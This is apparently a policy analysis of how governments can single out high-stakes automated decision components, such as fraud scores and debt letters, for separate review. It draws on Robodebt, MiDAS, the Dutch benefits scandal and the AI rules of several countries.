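If a proposal needs no new law, parliament gets no bill to debate. Answering that no new law is needed also lowers the project's score on risk forms. A UK project with no legal matters or legislation gets the lowest mark for legal complexity. In Australia, a high legal risk rating makes the overall rating high, but the legal rating depends largely on the Australian Government Solicitor's advice, the contracts and whether stakeholders are likely to sue. For Robodebt, that office had advised only on whether the government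 could spend the money.

This mechanism is the best documented because investigators could trace one sentence, the promise not to change how officials assessed income, to a person and a date. The Royal Commission recommended that budget proposals include the legal advice itself and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agreed with it. In February 2026 the prime minister's department told NACC that it had made these changes.

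The committee that proposed the Dutch IT reviews defined "project" to include pilots, programs and reorganizations, so that agencies could not use "semantic ruses" to avoid scrutiny. The definition appears in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Conclusions and recommendations*. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, later reported that Hans Verkruijsse, then the council's chair, said the line between projects and maintenance was becoming less clear. The council can also review maintenance, but only two of its 20 opinions in 2025 did so, and it complained of receiving too few requests. An agency that changes a fraud threshold as part of routine maintenance is unlikely to ask for a review.

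### Several owners and no one responsible

In a large program, each person can reasonably believe that somebody else has checked the law. NACC worked out what would probably have happened if the minister, Morrison, had asked why Robodebt no longer needed legislation. He would have asked Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, who would have asked Serena Wilson, who would have asked Murray Kimber. By then Kimber had accepted the view of Human Services, the department that wanted the scheme. Morrison would have received a reassuring answer from three levels of officials, based entirely on the opinion of the scheme's designers.

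NACC used this reasoning to clear Morrison of fault. The same reasoning implies that asking the obvious question might not have helped a reviewer. The question had to go to someone outside the chain, with the calculation attached.

New South Wales divides project reviews by type of spending, with separate frameworks for infrastructure, IT and running costs. A program registers under only one framework, according to its main type of investment, and reviewers assess the whole program under it. Infrastructure specialists would therefore review a fraud-scoring system inside a program that mostly pays for new offices, although under the policy they should seek expertise from the other frameworks.

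### Deceit, ignorance, pressure and haste

Deceit explains part of the Australian case. In February 2015, Withnell misled Social Services about the very feature its lawyers had objected to. Yet NACC concluded that by the time ministers approved the plan on March 25, Kimber and his colleague Paul McBride knew it still involved averaging. They had come to believe that this was the same in principle as the averaging officers had long used as a last resort, and so needed no new law. If NACC is right, the lie got the proposal through a difficult few weeks, but two of the officials it had deceived then knowingly accepted the method. Neither Michigan's system nor the Dutch risk model seems to have required a lie to get started.

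Ignorance of the law explains more, but not everything. NACC blamed "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed Robodebt, and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. It thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without new legislation, if at all. But LSJ, an Australian legal journal, reports that Social Services warned the designers throughout January and February 2015, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why they still didn't ask a lawyer.

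The evidence for political pressure differs by country. In the Netherlands, a television report on fraud preceded the model's hurried launch by days or weeks at most, which makes pressure the leading explanation. In Australia, the NACC accepted Morrison's sworn evidence that he never said he wanted to avoid legislation, and the officials it questioned agreed that he had not said so to them. It found that the pressure came from the deputy secretary, Malisa Golightly, who demanded that staff meet unrealistic deadlines and early cost estimates. The finding about Morrison concerns what he said, and officials may also have acted on what they assumed a self-described "welfare cop" would want.

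Haste and bundling are hard to separate because an annual budget creates both, by giving proposals the same deadline. NACC lists the rushed timetable among the causes, and barnoldlaw (2023), a legal blog, quotes the Royal Commission's remark that the plan went through Cabinet "with remarkable speed". Haste does not explain the Michigan case, where more than two years passed between the MiDAS contract and the launch. That was enough time to ask what the system did to people who never replied.

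| Explanation | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | No sign of it | Strong in February 2015, weaker by March | No sign of it at the launch |
| Ignorance or neglect of the law | Strong, on due process | Strong | Strong, on data protection |
| Political or management pressure | Some, to find more fraud | Strong inside the department | Strong |
| Haste | Weak | Strong | Strong |
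| Bundling | Some, in who checked the forms | Some, in what ministers read | Little or none |

Neglect of the law is the only explanation that is strong in all three countries. It is also the easiest to act on, because an agency can require an independent lawyer's opinion without first working out anyone's motives.

### Would the components have passed alone?

The Dutch model comes closest to an answer because it went into use on its own, not as part of a larger package. A rule that applied only to bundled components would have missed it, so the trigger for review has to be a component's effect on people. Michigan's fraud logic would probably also have passed on its own, because the agency's managers wanted automatic decisions and had already gone ahead against the advice of their head of policy.

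It is less clear whether a separate proposal would have stopped Robodebt in Australia. It would have gone to the same ministers, possibly with the same false sentence and the same "no" beside legislation. NACC also believed that other departments, especially Finance, must have understood that the savings came from automatic averaging, and that none of them saw a problem in what the proposal said. If so, closer reading by those departments would have achieved little. But NACC partly inferred this from the size of the savings. The Royal Commission wanted Finance to see the underlying assumptions, which suggests that Finance may not have understood the method so well. Independent legal advice would have been a stronger barrier than a separate page in the budget papers.

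All three cases are well known because they went wrong, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Suppose governments approve 100 high-stakes components in packages and 20 separately, and one in ten of each group turns out to be harmful. Ten of the twelve resulting scandals would come from packages. Someone who studied only the scandals might blame the packaging, even though the rate of harm was the same in both groups.

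Emails, drafts and testimony from the cases can establish how particular people came to approve or overlook a component, but they can't establish how often packages hide harm or how many harmful components ordinary reviews have quietly stopped. Audits of systems outside the famous scandals help a little. In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against its own framework, and six failed. A system can fail an audit without hurting anyone, and nine systems are too few to compare bundled components with separate ones, but the result makes it unlikely that the childcare benefits office was the only part of the Dutch government with weak controls.

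## Writing a trigger that separates high-stakes components

Several governments have written rules that single out systems by their effect on people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them. In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a budget office memo known as M-25-21, requires safeguards for "high-impact AI". The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* gives the rules for classifying them. Australia has a policy on how agencies use AI and is planning a framework for automated decisions.

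| Rule | Unit | Limited to AI? | Effect on people | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | A system | No | Makes or supports a decision that affects legal rights, privileges or interests | Now, for systems developed or bought after April 1, 2020, and older ones that change significantly |
| US memo | A use of AI | Yes | Output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect | Now; agencies had until April 2026 to document their safeguards |
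| EU AI Act | An AI system, judged by its intended purpose | Yes | Purpose is on a list that includes eligibility for public benefits, unless an exemption applies | From December 2, 2027 |
| Australian AI policy | A use of AI | Yes | Possible harm to people or influence on official decisions, among other criteria | Current version since December 2025 |
| Planned Australian framework | Automated decisions in federal agencies | Apparently not | Undecided | Not yet law |

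None of these rules covers a whole program, which helps a reviewer who wants to assess its components separately. The US memo specifies that it applies to the functions that rely on AI, not to the entire information system around them. A fraud score inside a new payment system would therefore need its own assessment, while the rest of the system would not.

### The word "AI"

A trigger that covers only AI components would have missed MiDAS and Robodebt. The US memo excludes systems whose behavior follows only from rules that people wrote, as well as robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a clerk's steps on a screen. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. The US memo sets no minimum complexity for AI, so it covers a learned model with three inputs but not a fixed rule that bills 800,000 people.

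The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, explains this limit by noting that the high-risk requirements address problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behavior. The law can sensibly leave out software that has neither. But an agency deciding which parts of a program to examine separately has a different purpose, and this limit would leave out two of the worst known cases.

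The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to systems that assist or replace human judgment, whether they use simple rules or generative AI. The guide excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

That exclusion could cause trouble, because Robodebt's averaging was also a calculation. An official who believed the law already allowed averaging could have classified the whole scheme as arithmetic. On a better reading of the guide, averaging replaced the judgment of a compliance officer, who used to collect payslips and decide what they showed. But a reviewer would see this only by comparing the new process with the old one.

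The directive also doesn't cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt under its own statute. That agency pays child benefits, which makes it the closest Canadian counterpart to the Dutch benefits office.

### How much influence counts

The rules differ widely in how they treat hiring software. Suppose a government agency receives 5,000 applications, a program ranks them, and a manager reads the top 100 and chooses whom to interview.

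In Canada, the program is covered. The guide lists résumé-screening tools that filter candidates for interviews, and it also covers software that only gives an officer a score or summary.

The EU's list also includes recruitment, but the AI Act exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome. The system must also do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, can never use the exemption. The ranking program would probably be ineligible for that reason alone. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) adds that under the Commission's guidelines, a provider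 cannot escape the high-risk category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

Under the memo, AI used for federal employment decisions is presumed to be high-impact. But in August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants usually isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

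OPM's argument may hold for the 100 applicants whose files the manager reads, but it can't hold for the other 4,900, because nobody has independently reviewed their data and the ranking is the only basis for rejecting them. The budget office's memo also says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

The phrase "principal basis" is even harder to apply to the Dutch risk model. Employees never saw the score and judged the selected claims independently of it, but by then the score had already delayed the family's payment. The US memo presumes that detecting fraud in government services is high-impact, though an official could still document a finding that this particular use is not. A trigger should therefore count everything that happens to a person because of the output, including what happens before anyone looks at the case.

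### Dates, old systems and pilots

The EU rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems on the market before the new date, and new copies of the same model, can continue without extra duties as long as their design stays the same. The 2024 version of the Act set a later deadline, August 2030, for systems meant for public authorities.

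A modernization program that starts now could therefore reach claimants before the rules apply. An agency could have a reason to launch early, since a fraud score launched in November 2027 would get more time to comply than one launched a month later. An organization that writes its own trigger can apply it immediately.

The trigger also needs to address pilots. The US memo exempts them from its minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. Agencies should still let people opt out where possible and apply the safeguards where practicable. Canada's rules cover any pilot whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. That approach is safer for benefits and debts, because a person wrongly billed in a trial faces the same debt as one billed after launch. The trigger can exclude purely technical tests on sample data.

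### What Australia has promised

The Robodebt Royal Commission made two recommendations on automation in general. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and departments should make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, technically and for fairness, bias and ease of use.

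Neither recommendation depends on a system being called "AI". Publishing Robodebt's business rules would also have exposed the averaging to anyone who knew welfare law. But the recommendations apply where a department already uses automated decisions, and don't specify which proposals need separate review beforehand.

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted the call to consider legislation. In July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). This only commits it to developing rules, so agencies have no new legal test to apply yet. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on September 7 to make a framework mandatory. Her *Automated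 Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) notes that the law the inquiry recommended in 2023 still doesn't exist.

From December 10, 2026, a narrower duty will require organizations to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use and what types of decisions those programs make. The disclosure could help an outsider discover a system like Robodebt, but the duty doesn't require anyone to examine the system before launch.

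### Six conditions for a trigger

The warning signs from the three cases, together with the legal definitions, suggest six conditions that a reviewer can check in a program's papers.

The first condition is an effect on a person's rights or money. The wording "can refuse, cut, delay, stop or reclaim" limits this condition to harmful outcomes, whereas "affects a person's payment" would include a component that only adjusts benefits for inflation. "Can" is also safer than the EU's "intended" because it covers document scanning, which isn't intended to cut a benefit but can do so by misreading a payslip.

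The second condition is the removal of a step where a person judged the case. The third is a default outcome that goes against someone who does not respond. Both depend on details that may not exist when the business case is written, so the agency needs to apply the trigger to the first proposal and again to the finished design.

The fourth is a savings forecast that depends on decisions against people. It is the hardest to hide, because officials who would rather not describe a method still have to advertise the savings to get the program funded.

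The fifth condition is the use of records for a new purpose, as with Michigan's quarterly wage totals.

The sixth condition is a large increase in the number of cases, because staff capacity limits how many cases a bad method can affect, and automation removes that limit. Canada's guide has a similar condition, under which a change in the client population is a reason to reassess an existing system. The guide sets no numerical threshold. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but a doubling of the annual caseload is a reasonable place to start.

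Requiring all six conditions would let the Dutch model through, since it neither removed a human judgment nor caused a large increase in cases. Requiring any one of them would catch harmless projects, such as a study that reuses old records to forecast demand for office space. The first condition should therefore be compulsory, with at least one of the others:

*A component needs separate review if its output can refuse, cut, delay, stop or reclaim a person's money, or restrict their liberty, health care, job, home or legal status, and if any of these statements is true or nobody knows the answer:*

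- *It removes a step at which a person judged the case.*
- *It produces an adverse outcome for someone who does not respond.*
- *The expected savings depend on decisions against people.*
- *It uses records for a new purpose.*
- *It at least doubles the number of cases in a year.*

A component that meets only the opening condition gets a check lasting a day or two. Counting unknown answers as "true" stops project teams from avoiding review by leaving the awkward parts of their plans blank.

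### The eight components under three triggers

The invented benefits agency's program shows how much the choice of trigger matters. The cost trigger below has a threshold of 5 million, the same number as the Dutch council's. The AI trigger covers learned and generative systems. For the effect trigger, suppose an address mismatch suspends a payment until the claimant replies, and the agency's own staff have fixed hours and pay.

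| Component | Cost trigger | AI trigger | Effect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud migration (48 million) | Review | No | No |
| Online portal (24 million) | Review | No | Short check, because rejecting a form can delay a payment |
| Document scanning (12 million) | Review | Review | Short check, because a misread payslip can change a benefit |
| Staff scheduling (6 million) | Review | No | No |
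| Chatbot (4 million) | No | Review | No |
| Address matching (3 million) | No | No | Review: adverse default, new use of records |
| Fraud score (2 million) | No | Review | Review: savings from refusals, new use of records |
| Automatic debt letters (1 million) | No | No | Review: all five further statements |

The cost trigger selects the four most expensive components and misses all three that can most easily hurt claimants. The AI trigger selects the fraud score but misses the debt letters, and it also sends document scanning and the chatbot to a full review. The effect trigger selects three components that together cost 6 million, so the other 94 percent of the budget can move ahead with two short checks.

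The effect trigger works least well for the chatbot, which it leaves out. If the chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she needn't report a part-time job, she may end up with a debt, even though the chatbot decided nothing. Canada's guide also leaves out a chatbot that only directs clients to government websites, but it includes one that recommends a course of action to officers. The agency should still test the chatbot's answers as part of ordinary quality control. If the chatbot later becomes an agent that can change a claimant's record, its output can cut a payment, so the trigger applies.

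### What the trigger would have found at the time

The next table applies the conditions to the three government cases, using only what was in plans, contracts or official statements when each system was being designed or launched.

| Condition | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse effect on money or rights | Yes, in the 2011 contract | Yes, in the March 2014 paper | Probably, in the 2013 list of measures against fraud |
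| Human step removed | Yes, in the design | Yes, in the March 2014 paper | No, it added a manual check |
| Adverse default outcome | Yes, in the logic trees | Yes, in the March 2014 paper | Unknown |
| Savings from adverse decisions | Probably, in the 2011 contract | Yes, in the January 2015 drafts | Unknown |
| Records put to a new purpose | Yes, in the decision rules | Yes, in the December 2014 draft | Yes, in the indicators the deputy ombudsman questioned in 2013 |
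| Large increase in cases | Likely, from the plan to reopen six years of claims | Yes, in the February 2015 proposal | No, staff capacity set the limit |

Robodebt would have met the trigger a year before ministers approved it, and would still have met it after the proposal was rewritten in February 2015. Withnell had the description of averaging removed, but the planned caseload and the savings stayed in. Either would have been enough to meet the trigger, and he couldn't have deleted the savings without losing the case for funding. The main advantage of several conditions over one is that a proposal can still meet the trigger after someone removes the evidence for one of them.

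The MiDAS contract alone would probably have led to a review, and applying the trigger again to the finished design would have extended that review to the default finding of fraud.

The result for the Dutch model is much less secure. Only one further condition was clearly visible, and it depended on an outsider's questions about nationality. Two answers were unknown because staff had left so little documentation. The rule about unknown answers would have settled the result, but only if somebody had applied the trigger to the model.

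The table is not an independent test of the trigger, because the trigger's conditions come partly from these same cases. A fairer test would use every component that an agency approved in a single year, such as 2018. Reviewers would apply the trigger to the original papers without knowing what happened next, then compare the results with later complaints and appeals. This would also show how many harmless components the trigger catches.

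A trigger also only sends a component to review, and the review would still have needed the power to stop it.

### Harmless components caught by mistake

Any trigger broad enough to catch a one-million debt letter will also catch harmless components. Suppose an agency plans 300 components in a year and 10 of them would cause serious harm. If the trigger catches 9 of those and 10 percent of the other 290, it sends 38 components to review, of which 29 are harmless. At 15 working days each, reviewing the harmless ones takes 435 days, roughly a year's work for two full-time reviewers. That staff time matters, but much less than the harm from a scheme that sends out 10,000 false debts.

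Delays from review also harm the people waiting for a useful component. If the agency has underpaid disabled claimants and writes software to find and repay them, a two-month review delays their money by two months. Under the proposed wording, that component would not trigger review if it could only increase payments.

Faster approvals are harder to classify. If an agency dismisses half its caseworkers because software now approves some claims, the remaining claimants will wait longer, even though the software can't deny a claim. Similarly, under the European Commission's guidance, a system that identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the rule on benefits as long as nobody uses its outputs to prioritize people, exclude them or otherwise influence their access.

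Agencies can apply even a narrowly worded trigger too broadly. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He was right about some uses, since software that drafts a job announcement doesn't need an impact assessment, but OPM was wrong to put the evaluation of applicants in the same group. Its memo also reminded agencies that a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool. That reminder is worth repeating in any trigger, because project managers will resist a label they regard as a ban.

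Two adjustments would reduce the number of unnecessary reviews. An agency could review closely related components together, as the US memo encourages when their uses and risks are similar. It could also adopt Canada's exclusion for clear legal criteria, but require a lawyer to confirm in writing that the software applies the law as it stands and to include a worked example for a person with irregular circumstances.

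The third adjustment is to let a project avoid review by making its component safer. For example, if an address mismatch led to a phone call while payments continued, and no later step could stop them automatically, the matching would no longer delay anyone's money and would not need the review.

### Borrowing the rule against splitting projects

A trigger with a threshold gives people a reason to split their projects. In the invented program, address matching, the fraud score and the debt letters together cost 6 million, which is above the cost trigger's threshold, but each one alone is below it. The effect trigger has the same weakness where it counts cases. Robodebt's planned 866,857 interventions over four years come to about 18,000 a month. Staff used to do 20,000 reviews a year, so an official who presented each month as a separate project could have reported no increase.

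Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study major actions that significantly affect the environment. Without a rule against segmentation, the courts' term for splitting up a project, an agency could divide a highway into short sections and find that none of them had a significant effect.

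*Thomas v. Peterson*, a 1985 appeals court ruling, shows how the rule works. The US Forest Service planned a road in an Idaho forest so that loggers could reach the timber, and it assessed the road without the timber sales. The court required it to assess them together, because neither would have gone ahead without the other. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), another appeals court applied the same idea to a gas pipeline. The company had upgraded one line through four interdependent projects, close together in time, and the federal regulator had assessed one of them without properly considering the rest. Courts often ask whether a project has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building even without the others.

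The American rule weakened in 2025. The White House withdrew its general regulations on environmental reviews, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Court regarded those as separate projects and told judges to defer to agencies on where to draw the line. Challengers can still argue that truly interdependent parts should be treated as one project, but that argument is now harder to win.

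In the EU, the rule comes from the Court of Justice's reading of the directive on environmental impact assessment. Ireland had set size thresholds for projects such as peat extraction and forest planting. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court held that these thresholds were unlawful because they ignored cumulative effects, so small projects could escape assessment even if together they did serious damage. In 2004, the Court rejected Spain's argument that a 13-kilometer stretch of railway was too short to need an assessment, because the stretch was part of a line of about 250 kilometers between Valencia and Tarragona. It applied the same reasoning in 2008 to the rebuilding of Madrid's ring road, which the city had handled as separate projects.

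American courts mostly look at whether the parts depend on one another, while the EU Court looks more at what they do together. A trigger for automated decisions needs both ideas, the first to determine what counts as one component and the second to count cases.

The exemption for preparatory tasks in the EU's AI Act could make splitting especially tempting. A developer could describe one system as comparing records, a second as sorting the differences and a third as drafting letters, so that each looked minor. The Act partly prevents this by not allowing the exemption for systems that profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also include a section on AI systems that form part of complex systems. In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended legal advice on the "end-to-end" exchange of data between the tax office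 and the benefits agency, which would cover every transfer of records, from first to last.

Two sentences would add the rule to the trigger:

*Parts that the agency would not build without one another count as one component. Pilots, batches and extensions of the same method count together when calculating the number of cases.*

Under the second sentence, Robodebt's first 866,857 interventions and its later extension to another 780,000 people would have counted as one scheme of more than 1.6 million.

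Parts of a program must depend on each other to count as a single component. Otherwise, a program manager could misuse the first sentence to bundle everything again, arguing that the debt letters need the matched addresses, which need the migrated database. The letters do need the database, but the agency would move its records off ageing machines even if it never sent a letter. The income comparison, the debt calculation and the demand for repayment form one component because, in this program, none of them has any use without the other two. A reviewer should examine those three together and let the migration proceed.

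## Making sure the trigger is applied

Somebody has to compare each component with the trigger and record whether it applies. Under most existing rules, that person works for the agency that owns the system, and often for the program itself. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, Canada's directive makes the assistant deputy minister who runs the program responsible for the system's impact assessment, unless the head of the department names someone else. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that each public body is responsible for classifying its own AI systems correctly. The argument for self-classification is that the owner already knows what the system does, which an outsider would have to learn.

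### California's count of zero

A 2023 state law requires the California Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. In 2024 the department emailed 204 agencies a form containing this definition, and 198 replied. None reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

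Two California departments reported that they used no high-risk automation, but CalMatters (2025), a news outlet, pointed to systems that cast doubt on their answers. The corrections department used COMPAS, software that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. The employment department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and at the end of 2020 it paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said that agencies interpret the law themselves and that he knew only what they reported.

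Researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson then asked for the data behind the report. They write in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026) that they received a single spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" for each agency.

For the second inventory, released in June 2026, the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies and interviewed those that reported a system. The *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS and the Thomson Reuters fraud scores. Johnson reports in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had been using COMPAS for at least a decade. The legal definition had not changed, so the earlier "no" for COMPAS was wrong by the state's own standard.

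Another system on the new list, the California Static Risk Assessment, scores people from 1 to 5 based on their criminal records, age and gender. This is very close to an automated decision, because anyone who scores 5 is ineligible for a program that lets prisoners serve part of their sentence in the community, and the corrections department cannot change an automated score. A prisoner who disputes a score has to appeal instead to the county that supplied the criminal record.

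The interviews were an improvement, but they mainly guarded against over-reporting. Six agencies withdrew seven systems they had first reported as high-risk, and the technology department agreed each time. Most of these withdrawals look correct, since they included a cybersecurity tool and two systems for traffic research. But the department describes no interviews with the other 165 agencies that returned the survey, which had answered "no" from the start. Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that are still missing. One has led to cuts in home care for disabled people, and the other predicts the health risks of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for low-income people.

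### Chinook and the meaning of "support"

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, processes applications for temporary stays with Chinook, an in-house tool based on Microsoft Excel. *Probing automation in Canada's immigration processes* (Zyfi, 2023) reports that officers used it in 32 offices abroad. *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), IRCC's briefing for parliament's immigration committee, states that the department's analytics and automation systems "operate independently of Chinook" and comply with the directive on automated decisions. This treats Chinook as a way of working through files, with an officer still deciding each one, rather than as an automation system.

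Zyfi compared Chinook with a definition of automated decision support that includes any information technology designed to directly support a human decision maker. Chinook easily fits that definition, but a good search function might too, so the definition alone can't settle the argument. It matters more whether the tool changes what an officer reads.

An IRCC sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made offices 18 to 30 percent more efficient, partly by reducing the effect of slow computers and connections and partly by shortening the review of each application. Less waiting for pages to load doesn't harm applicants, but if officers also read less of each file, some applicants could lose the benefit of evidence they sent in. IRCC's figures don't show whether this happens. The 2022 briefing also mentions managing "indicators" within Chinook, and a reviewer would need to know whether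 these draw attention to particular applicants.

IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) reports that the department was conducting an impact assessment of Chinook by February 2024, following the committee's recommendations. That was more than three years after the department measured the tool's effect in working offices. A trigger that counts unknown answers as "true" would have required the assessment earlier, even without agreement on what "support" means.

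### What the registers contain

Several governments publish registers of their algorithms, which should make it easier to spot components their owners have misclassified, but so far the registers mostly list what agencies chose to report.

The UK published its standard for such records in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in 2024. Data in Government (2025), a government blog, counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, so the register had about six before the mandate took hold. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI site, puts the total at 125. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official who had to get departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that teams did not submit records just because they had agreed to in a meeting, so her team also had to plan how to approach them.

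The Government Digital Service says departments have published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025. This leaves out newer tools, tools nobody identified, and the public bodies attached to departments. The records cover any tool that significantly influences decisions or interacts with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The total of 125 therefore doesn't show how many are high-stakes components and how many are chatbots.

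The Dutch national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, reported in 2024 that government organizations had rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk. It warned that organizations have an incentive to rate systems lower, because a lower rating spares them the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. Members of the Dutch senate cited the same report as finding that only 5 percent of high-risk systems were in the public register. Five percent of 30 would be one and a half systems, so the figure probably refers to a larger group.

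The Dutch register had grown to 1,000 algorithms by September 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter on whether to make registration a legal duty. Parliament had also asked every ministry for a plan to register "impactful" algorithms as well as high-risk AI. The prime minister's ministry had one algorithm in the register in July 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025).

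US federal agencies have published inventories of their AI uses since 2021. *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons* (Siegel Singh, 2026) reports that many agencies at first failed to disclose all their uses. Even a complete inventory would not show that every high-impact use has its safeguards, because the budget office's memo allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive them for a particular use. A reviewer should therefore check each entry for waivers as well as for the high-impact label.

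Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems can still be high-risk, as the Dutch risk model was, even though only employees of the benefits office ever used it. Das and colleagues also found that the entries emphasize technical capabilities and include little about how much judgment staff exercise or how uncertain the results are. Reviewers need that information to tell whether a score amounts to a decision.

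### How components escape, and what it costs to stop them

A component can escape review just because it is called a tool, as Chinook was, or a pilot. California's technology department distinguishes a proof of concept, which uses no operational data, from a limited live version whose decisions officials may use. In practice, it can be hard to tell which one a project is. In 2025 a California State University campus worked on a customized generative model to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications, then dropped it in October. The university called it a proof of concept but listed job applicants as the people affected, so it is unclear whether the model used real applications. Johnson also says that the state's inventory omits the generative AI pilots that the governor's office supports.

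The countermeasure is to presume that a component is covered until its owner shows otherwise. The owner of a pilot would have to show that no real person's case depends on it, and the owner of a tool would have to show what it changes for the person at the end of the process. This requires paperwork even for components that are obviously harmless. If an agency has 400 components and each form takes an hour, the paperwork would take one person ten weeks.

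A component can also escape review by being classed as a preparatory step. California's rehabilitation department withdrew a system for analyzing its case data because it produced only "compilations of data", which the law excludes. That may be right, but the published explanation doesn't cover what staff do with the compilations. The technology department's checklist also distinguished outputs that people use for immediate decisions from those that feed into a fuller review. But the Dutch risk model fed into a fuller review and still held up people's money.

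Project staff tend to see only their own step, so someone outside the program should classify the component by following its output until it reaches a person. The reviewer could be a lawyer or internal auditor who doesn't report to the program's senior responsible owner. Canada's directive already allows this for the impact assessment, so it wouldn't always need a new rule. It takes more time, because the reviewer has to work through a sample case and can't rely on the project team's description. Social Services relied on such a description with Robodebt.

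Some owners say a component only applies a rule. California's department for health care access withdrew a funding portal partly because it used no machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". This reason fits California's definition, which has the same gap for fixed rules as the US and EU definitions. The department also said the portal did not materially affect any individual, which would be a much better reason if only organizations apply for the money.

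Outsiders can examine this reasoning only because California published it. Agencies should publish every "not high-risk" finding with its reasons, in a short paragraph stating what the component does to a person. The paragraph takes little work to write, though somebody has to check it, and some agencies will object that publication helps fraudsters. California's employment department gave that reason in 2025 when it refused to say whether it still used its fraud scores. A year later, the state published the system's name, supplier, purpose and categories of data. An agency can disclose that a high score leads to a request for documents without disclosing what raises the score.

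The last way high-risk AI can escape review is as part of a larger program. California's corrections department runs a "Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System", a name that suggests record-keeping. But the system includes an instrument that recommends how severely to punish a parole violation and a calculation that recommends whether to keep someone on parole. The department did report this system in the second inventory, but a reviewer who saw only the title could easily have passed over it.

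Withholding money until a component has been classified makes it harder to hide one in this way. The finance office would release funds component by component, so anything missing from the list would get none. This causes delay, which also puts pressure on the classifier to say "no" quickly. Holding back only the money for the unclassified components helps. In the invented benefits agency's program, that might be 6 million out of 100 million while the cloud migration goes ahead. Holding up the debt letters would still delay the 60 million they are supposed to recover, so the finance office should not classify them.

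### Auditing a random sample

Even with these measures, some components will end up in the wrong group. An agency can estimate how many by having auditors re-examine a random sample of the components it classed as low-risk.

Suppose 20 of 400 such components, or 5 percent, are misclassified. If the auditors draw 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are correctly classified is roughly 0.95 to the 60th power, or 0.046. The auditors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. The exact figure is slightly higher, at 96 percent, because they never draw the same component twice.

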